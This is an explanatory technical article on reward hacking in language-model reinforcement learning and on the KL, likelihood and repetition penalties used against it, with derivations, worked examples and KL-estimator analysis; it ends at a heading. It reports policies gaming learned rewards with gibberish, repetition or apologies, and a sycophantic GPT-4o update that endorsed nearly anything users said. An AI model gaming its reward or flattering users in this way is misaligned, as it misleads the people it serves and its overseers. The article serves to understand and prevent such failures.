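# KL penalties, likelihood terms and repetition penalties against reward hacking in language-model reinforcement learning

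## Why text breaks down when only the learned reward counts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would be too expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until it scores well with the second model. The score only approximates what people think, so an answer can score well even if people would dislike it. A language model trained hard on this score may produce strings of unrelated words, repeat one phrase over and over, or write smooth prose that scores well because of surface features but helps nobody. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that fail to improve, or even harm, what it should measure.

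The usual defence is to add terms to the training objective that keep the text coherent. The most common is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Other terms reward text to which a language model assigns high probability, or subtract reward for repeated phrases. Their purpose is easiest to see in a model that OpenAI researchers trained without them in 2019.

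### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it computes one number per token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A program then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

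$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent, so programs add their logarithms instead. A token with probability one half contributes −0.69 to the log-probability of the response, and a token with probability one in a thousand contributes −6.9.

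Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which for a language model is the distribution above over responses to a prompt. The model generates a response, the response receives a single number (the reward), and training changes $\theta$ so that responses with better-than-expected reward become more probable. When a checker produces the reward, for example by comparing the response with the known answer to a mathematics problem, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model and is called a learned reward.

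A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one score instead of token probabilities. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked for the best, and trained the reward model to score that one highest. Later work mostly uses pairs. The reward model $r$ then learns scores for which

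$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

matches the labellers' choices. Only differences between scores enter the formula. The data therefore fix how responses of the kinds that labellers saw rank against one another, and leave open what score any other kind of text should get.

Most training uses one of two algorithms. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which generates a batch of responses and takes a few gradient steps on it. At each step, PPO divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so pushing the ratio past that range brings no further gain. A separate network, the value model, predicts the reward from each point in the response, and PPO credits each token with the difference between the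 outcome and that prediction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, it samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but in both algorithms clipping limits only each individual update, so many small updates in the same direction can still move the policy very far.

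### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score used in training. It stands in for the gold reward, a better judgement that may come from people or, in experiments, from a stronger model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between the two by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, trained a policy using only a proxy's reward, and scored the results with both models. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

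The stretch after the peak is called overoptimisation. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has really improved on the proxy, but the proxy never exactly matched the intended goal.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same curve for rubric rewards, a newer kind of reward in which a model grades each response against written criteria. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

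### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model is trained on text from an earlier language model. As the policy changes, its output looks less like that text, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how badly it does so in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They sorted the responses that a policy generated during RLHF into familiar ones, in which every token was one that the reward model's training data made possible at that point, and unfamiliar ones. They then paired each response with another to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed 75.91% of the time on familiar responses, about as often as on the reward model's ordinary test set, but only 58.10% of the time on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would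 give 50%. The share of unfamiliar responses grew as training went on.

Optimisation makes a reward model's errors more harmful than they would be if they were rare and random. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Among many candidate responses, the highest-scoring tend to be those with a large error in their favour, and the largest errors lie in unfamiliar text. Once the policy finds an overrated response, reinforcement learning makes that response more probable, the next batch contains more responses like it, and the best-scoring of those become more probable in turn. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, argues that the reward model must be reliable in whatever region the optimiser reaches, as well as accurate on held-out comparisons.

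A reward model can mark down nonsense in general and still score some gibberish above good answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model at the top of a public ranking. It scored random token strings at −3.42 on average and GPT-5's answers at +17.48, but gave +33.64 or more to gibberish that reinforcement learning had discovered. A search for higher scores will find such exceptions.

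### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy is one of two quantities that describe how a policy changes under this pressure. It measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and is the average negative log-probability of the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, and one that chooses evenly among ten responses has ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. An entropy bonus adds this quantity to the objective to discourage the policy from settling on a single output.

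The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. For a policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen model and usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to responses, and positive otherwise. If the policy always gives one response, and the reference model would give it one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Swapping the two models changes the result, because the divergence is an average over the first model's responses.

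### What happened without a KL penalty in 2019

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue an excerpt from a novel with 24 more tokens. The reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, as estimated by a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The researchers normally used a KL penalty in such training, but they also published samples from two runs without it.

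When Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model on the reward alone, it stopped responding to the prompt. They show two samples for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six are the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" One of the excerpts ends with "He had given her so much and she", which the unmodified model continued with "had been unable to give it back."

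The second run added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. If that figure covers the whole continuation, it is 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to about three and a half equally likely choices at each position. The samples became more varied but were still incoherent mixes of a small set of words and phrases, including "instantly", the name Liam, the word fragment "prisingly" and "Love this ride". Both policies reached a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment.

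The classifier had probably learned from product reviews which words go with praise, but not to give low scores to text that doesn't form sentences. The entropy bonus could not correct this because it rewards variety of any kind. The policy with the highest possible entropy picks every token uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, which produces noise. A KL penalty also favours variety, but it compares the output with a model of real text, which gives these strings almost no probability.

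This small, early demonstration relies on one weak reward, very short outputs and a handful of printed samples. It shows that text can collapse completely while the score looks excellent, but it does not show how often that happens with present-day models and rewards.

### Three kinds of bad output with a high score

Gibberish is text that has broken down as language, wholly or in places. The 2019 samples broke down completely. In the story-writing experiments in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the breakdown was only partial. A model trained directly on a self-verification signal put stray non-English tokens into otherwise readable fiction. One story has a run of symbols where it should give a length of time.

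Repetitive text can consist entirely of ordinary words. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an answer that just repeats the word "JavaScript". Milder repetition is detectable only by counting. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, an index of repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58 when a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on a baseline rubric reward. Under the paper's own method, the index fell to 7.52, so the rise depends on how the reward is built.

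Fluent text that exploits the scorer is the hardest to catch, because it reads well. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored, although the answer was wrong and in the wrong format. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to score apologies highly, and a policy that kept producing them until training collapsed. In the best-known example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that endorsed nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that a reward built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version.

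These kinds of failure overlap. For example, the string from the 2019 run without a penalty is both gibberish and repetition. Distinguishing them is still useful because a term that measures how probable a text is as language clearly penalizes gibberish but penalizes a well-phrased apology much less.

Broken text does not always come from reward hacking. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors, reports nonsensical and repetitive outputs during training and attributes them to instability of the model. Aggressively limiting the size of the gradients worked in that case. If broken outputs do not score higher than sound ones, the reward is probably not what is driving them.

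### The general objective

With all the stabilising terms in place, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,L(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{rep}(y)\big]$$

where the averages run over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each term.

- The learned reward $r$ pulls the policy towards responses that people should prefer.
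- The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, and so nearer to text that the reward model can judge.
- The likelihood term $L$ keeps the language natural, either by rewarding outputs that a frozen language model finds probable or by keeping human-written text probable under the policy.
- The repetition penalty $\mathrm{rep}(y)$ takes away reward for word or token sequences that recur in a response.

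Setting a term's weight to zero removes that term. Lambert's *Regularization* treats the reward with a KL penalty as the standard form and the likelihood term as an addition that OpenAI made for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Current practice tends to use less regularisation. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a small fixed KL weight $\beta$ as usual and no KL term at all in many recipes for RLVR, where the reward is much less prone to overoptimisation than a reward model's score.

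## What a KL penalty does to the best policy

A KL penalty changes which policy scores best on the training objective. For a given reward, reference model and coefficient β, the best policy has an exact formula. The formula shows how much reward a piece of gibberish needs before that policy produces it often. It also explains part of the variety that models lose in reinforcement learning.

### Origins in music and dialogue

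The use of the penalty in language models grew out of earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of composition, such as staying in key. Because they knew the rules were an incomplete measure of a good tune, they used a frozen copy of the original network to keep the new one close to it. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The models kept close to the frozen copy had higher average log-probabilities, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

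In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch, and staying close to the frozen copy would have preserved this repetition. Reinforcement learning cut the share almost to zero, but only because the reward deducted 100 for each such repetition. When Jaques and colleagues applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters, they found that the model could exploit the reward with long runs of carbon atoms, so they had to add a penalty for those too.

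Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained on 14,232 recorded exchanges and rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation. Without a KL penalty, a chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Human raters rated its fluency 3.24 out of 7, compared with 2.36 without the penalty.

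Some of that gap may not come from exploiting the reward, because learning from a fixed set of recordings also makes value estimates unreliable, and the penalty helps with that too. The penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original model did, but raters did not judge their conversations any better, so the penalty had prevented damage but had not made the reward a good measure of conversation quality.

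Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this work and applied it to GPT-2 with a learned reward. They subtracted it from the score of each response:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average deduction over the policy's responses equals β times the KL divergence. The next section covers how to estimate that average from samples. Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

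### Why reward alone favours a single response

Average reward is the average of the responses' scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises the average. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, or splits it in any way among responses that tie for the top. The 2019 run without a penalty, which printed one string for three unrelated excerpts, came close to this.

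Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse onto a single response is a different problem from reward hacking. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text. A flawed reward makes the collapse worse because the one remaining response may be garbage.

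A single output may seem enough for tasks like translation or summarization, where the user may only care about the best one. Korbak and colleagues partly agree, but they note that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. In addition, methods that compare many samples often beat the single most probable output.

### Deriving the best policy

To find the best policy with a KL penalty, take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

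$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

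The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the identity to show that any other policy falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this result is a property of the objective, so it holds whether the developer uses PPO, GRPO or any other algorithm.

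Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. It cancels, however, when one compares two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this comparison:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

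Under this equation, a response that is less probable than another under the reference model needs β more reward for each nat of difference to become equally likely under the best policy. At β = 0.1, gibberish that is 200 nats less probable than a sensible answer needs 20 more points of reward. A softmax gives every token some probability, so no string has a reference probability of exactly zero, and a large enough finite reward can make any string likely.

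In practice, training approaches $\pi^*$ slowly. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward. They estimated the best policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, their policies still earned noticeably less than the best policy at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at modest divergences, because at larger ones the continuations with most of the weight are too rare under the reference model for sampling to find.

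### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the best policy is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Ordinary inoffensive sentences keep their relative frequencies, so the language stays fluent and varied.

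On this view, training with the KL penalty is variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute. To derive the objective this way, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text meets the goal and show that average reward minus the KL divergence is a lower bound on the log-probability of "yes". Maximising this bound moves the policy towards the posterior.

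This reading separates two failures that can look the same in the policy's outputs. The developer may have defined a bad target, or training may have failed to reach a good one. More optimisation helps in the second case. But if the reward model overrates gibberish so much that $\pi^*$ often produces it, more optimisation moves the trained policy towards producing it too.

Korbak and colleagues also note that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They add that it offers little help in choosing β.

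### Four outputs, worked through

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A is a good answer, with reference probability 0.3 and reward 2. B is a duller but more common answer, with probability 0.6 and reward 1. C is a poor answer, with probability 0.1 and reward 0. D is gibberish that the reference model produces one time in a million, but the reward model scores it at 8.

At β = 1, the weights before rescaling are $0.3e^2\approx2.217$ for A, $0.6e\approx1.631$ for B, 0.1 for C and $10^{-6}e^8\approx0.003$ for D. They add up to 3.951, so D gets 0.08% of the probability. The table gives the best policy for this and several other objectives.

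| Objective | β | A | B | C | D (gibberish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | – | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Reward alone | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 1 | 56.1% | 41.3% | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 0.5 | 55.0% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 29.8% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 0.4 | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 90.3% |
| Reward with entropy bonus only | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 99.6% |
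| Reward with reference likelihood only | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with reference likelihood only | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with reference likelihood only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The KL penalty works well at β = 1 but has failed by β = 0.4. The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds are 300,000 to 1 against D relative to A. The reward is the evidence, and it multiplies the odds for D by $e^{6/\beta}$, which is about 400 at β = 1 and 3.3 million at β = 0.4. A and D are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log-probability, which happens at β = 6/12.6, or about 0.476.

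Average reward does not reveal this. Under the best policy, it rises from 1.5 at β = 1 to 3.6 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.4, which would look like success on a chart. The KL divergence from the reference model rises much faster over the same values of β, from 0.17 nats to 3.9 and then 12.2.

The example has only one overrated output, with a score chosen to make the effect visible. With a real reward model, the safe range of β depends on how large the scoring errors can get, especially on whether their distribution has a heavy tail.

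### Splitting the penalty into entropy and likelihood

Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence splits the penalty into two familiar quantities:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and the other term is the average log-likelihood of its outputs under the reference model. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that the reference model finds probable, both with weight β. In their dialogue paper, Jaques and colleagues wrote that the likelihood part is meant to steer the chatbot towards realistic language, and the entropy part to keep it from settling on a few dull replies.

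With the entropy bonus alone, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and doesn't depend on the reference model. D's rarity under the reference model therefore no longer lowers its probability, which is 99.6% at β = 1.

The four-output example makes the entropy bonus look better than it is, because a real model can produce far more gibberish strings. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ different continuations of 24 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if every gibberish string scored zero, a single good continuation would need a reward of about 260β to be as probable as all the gibberish combined.

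With the likelihood term alone, the best policy again collapses onto a single output. The objective is the average of $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the best policy gives probability 1 to the output with the highest total, which is B at β = 2, A at β = 1 and D at β = 0.4. This total is β times the logarithm of the output's weight in the KL formula, so the chosen output is always the most probable one under the KL-penalised optimum. D takes over at the same point, β = 0.476, but here its probability jumps from 0 to 1.

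In the simplest version of *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues added the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. The best policy under this reward always played the same note in the same situation, so they had to turn the learned values into probabilities afterwards to get varied melodies. Developers who use likelihood as a reward in its own right face the same problem.

Since a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, adding another one upsets the balance. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a KL penalty of weight β together with an extra entropy bonus of weight η:

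$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The exponent on the reference probability is now below one, which flattens the reference distribution. With β = η = 1, each reference probability is replaced by its square root, so D is weighted like a one-in-a-thousand output instead of one in a million. Its share rises from 0.08% to 1.7%, even though the extra bonus also halves the weight on the reward.

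### How the best policy loses diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that at commonly used KL penalty strengths the best policy is itself narrow, so even perfect training will remove most of the alternative responses, although developers often count on the penalty to preserve variety. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the best policy makes the higher-reward one about $10^{43}$ times as probable, even though a difference of that size in a learned reward may be only noise.

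*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its reasoning is that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the best policy. The mathematics is right, but that probability could be $10^{-43}$, and no user would ever see such a response. GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, that all the good responses should have a high probability, is therefore more useful.

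When two answers have equal rewards, as all correct answers do in RLVR, the reward term in the comparison vanishes. The best policy then keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the value of β. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the best policy will be too, and lowering β won't change that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2 and rewarding both equally. Across a range of β values, all but one run ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts less collapse, since the optimum should keep the original odds and never settle on 2. Something in the training process probably contributed, perhaps chance differences in early samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level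 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the average-reward objective itself, which the KL term only counteracts, and only when carefully tuned.

The penalty also suppresses good answers that are rare under the reference model. In the four-output calculation, a brilliant answer with the same reference probability and reward as the gibberish output D would also get a probability of 0.08% at β = 1. *SAGE* (2026) describes this problem in mathematical reasoning, where the penalty concentrates the policy on the reference model's usual approaches and suppresses unusual ones even when they earn a reward.

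Several papers propose changing the objective so that the policy keeps producing more of the good answers. One option is to reverse the divergence and penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's outputs and so increases the penalty when the policy stops producing any of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse under pass-or-fail rewards to the usual direction of the KL divergence and suggests that objectives using the other direction could avoid it. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the direction matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and that either penalty can yield an optimal policy with a narrow range of answers.

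The direction of the KL penalty matters a great deal for keeping out gibberish. With the reversed penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the best policy is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four outputs at β = 1, it gives D a probability of about 85%, compared with 0.08% under the usual penalty. Even at β = 5, D's probability is 26%. The reversed penalty penalizes the policy for dropping A, B or C, but barely penalizes it for adding an output that the reference model almost never writes.

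GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy keeps the usual penalty and changes the rewards. It finds the response most probable under the reference model among those that score above a threshold, then adjusts the others' rewards so that all the responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs with this remedy produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative prompts, the version with the usual penalty scored 1.45 on a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

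The adjustment cancels the KL penalty on improbable text. With a reliable checker, this makes rare correct answers more probable, but with a learned reward it also makes overrated gibberish more probable. In the four-output example at β = 1, with the threshold set at 2, D's probability would rise from 0.08% to 36%, the same as A's.

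## Computing the KL penalty in a training run

The formula for the best policy assumes an exact KL divergence, which is an average over every response the policy could write. A training run has only a few sampled responses per prompt, so the program estimates the penalty from those. Developers use several estimation methods, and some of these methods train the policy against a different penalty from the one in the objective, or against no penalty.

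### From a sampled response to a log-ratio

Lambert's example code follows these steps:

1. The policy generates a response, token by token.
2. The program runs the policy and the reference model once each over the finished text. At every position, both models output a score for each possible next token.
3. A softmax turns the scores into log-probabilities, and the program keeps the one for the token that the response actually contains.
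4. The program subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. This gives a log-ratio for each token, and the sum over tokens is the log-ratio of the whole response.

A token with probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference model has a log-ratio of 6.8 nats. The log-ratio is negative when a token is less probable under the policy than under the reference model.

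Keeping one number per position saves memory. An exact KL divergence at each position needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or about 50 million numbers per model for GPT-2 and a 1,000-token response. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives this memory requirement as the reason for estimating the divergence from samples.

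The sampled estimate is noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that it can even be negative, although the true divergence never is. Their alternative uses Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. At each position of the sampled response, it averages over all possible next tokens, which brings back some of the memory use that sampling avoids.

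### Subtracting from the reward or adding to the loss

The custom with PPO is to subtract the penalty from the reward. The reward model gives one score for the whole response, but every token $y_t$ has its own log-ratio $\ell_t$, so the reward becomes a list with one entry per token:

$$R_t=-\beta\,\ell_t\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program treats each log-ratio as a fixed number, like the reward model's score. PPO then makes tokens more or less probable according to the rewards that follow them.

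GRPO instead made it common to add a KL term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The program computes the term from the sampled tokens and differentiates it directly with respect to the policy's weights.

The choice also affects how strong the penalty is for a given β. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group but leaves a KL term in the loss unscaled. If half the responses in a group score 1 and the other half score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the reward and makes the penalty half as strong relative to it. For penalties in the reward, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, recommend subtracting the penalty before any such scaling, so that β still sets its strength relative to the reward.

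### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three quantities that a program can compute from a sample and average to estimate the divergence. With $\delta=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a sampled $y$, they are

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta$$

The log-ratio from the steps above is $k_1$. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values vary widely and are often negative. The estimator $k_2$ squares the log-ratio, so it is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. Schulman added $\delta-1$ to $k_1$ to get $k_3$. This term offsets much of the variation in $k_1$, and it averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the average of $k_3$ is still exactly the KL divergence.

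Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference model. The true KL divergence is $0.8\ln1.6+0.2\ln0.4$, or 0.193 nats.

| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

Another way to avoid negative values is to replace them with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* reports that the AlpacaFarm training code did this. In this example, replacing the negative values of $k_1$ with zero nearly doubles the average, to 0.376.

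Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. With a true divergence of 0.5, $k_2$ was 25% too high on average, while $k_3$ was still correct on average and varied least. He concluded that $k_3$ seemed strictly better.

This advantage disappears when the policy is much narrower than the reference. Liu and colleagues sampled from a bell curve one fifth as wide as the reference curve, where the true divergence was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of $k_3$ ranged from 1.5 to 26.7, while $k_1$'s stayed near 0.7. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy, so $k_3$ may be least reliable late in training, when the policy has drifted furthest from the reference.

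### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Changing the policy's weights changes the KL divergence in two ways: it alters the log-ratio of each response, and it alters how often the policy produces that response. For any estimator $k$, the gradient of its average therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{term in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{term in the reward}}$$

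Differentiating a term in the loss gives only the part on the left, because the program treats the samples as fixed. Putting the term in the reward gives only the part on the right. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found several open-source projects with code that did not account for this.

The table below gives the average gradient with respect to A's logit in the two-token example. The logit is the score that the softmax turns into a probability. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive number lowers A's probability from 0.8 towards the reference model's 0.5. The correct gradient of the KL penalty is 0.222.

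| Estimator | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | −0.050 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

When $k_1$ is used in the loss, it has no effect on average. The reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the policy's own log-probability averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. The term therefore adds noise to the gradient without penalizing divergence from the reference model, even though the logged KL value is correct.

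Differentiating $k_2$ gives the log-ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, the same term that $k_1$ contributes to the gradient when it is used in the reward. This means $k_2$ gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

When used in the loss, $k_3$ gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. This gradient comes entirely from the added $\delta-1$ term, since the $k_1$ part contributes nothing on average. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying $\delta-1$ by any constant would scale the gradient by that constant but leave the estimated value correct. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on a term that Schulman chose only to reduce noise.

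Using $k_3$ as the penalty in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model in this example. The policy gives B a lower probability than the reference model does, and $k_1$ counteracts this with a negative penalty on B. But $k_3$ is positive for both tokens and larger for B, so training makes B even less likely.

### What each direction of KL punishes

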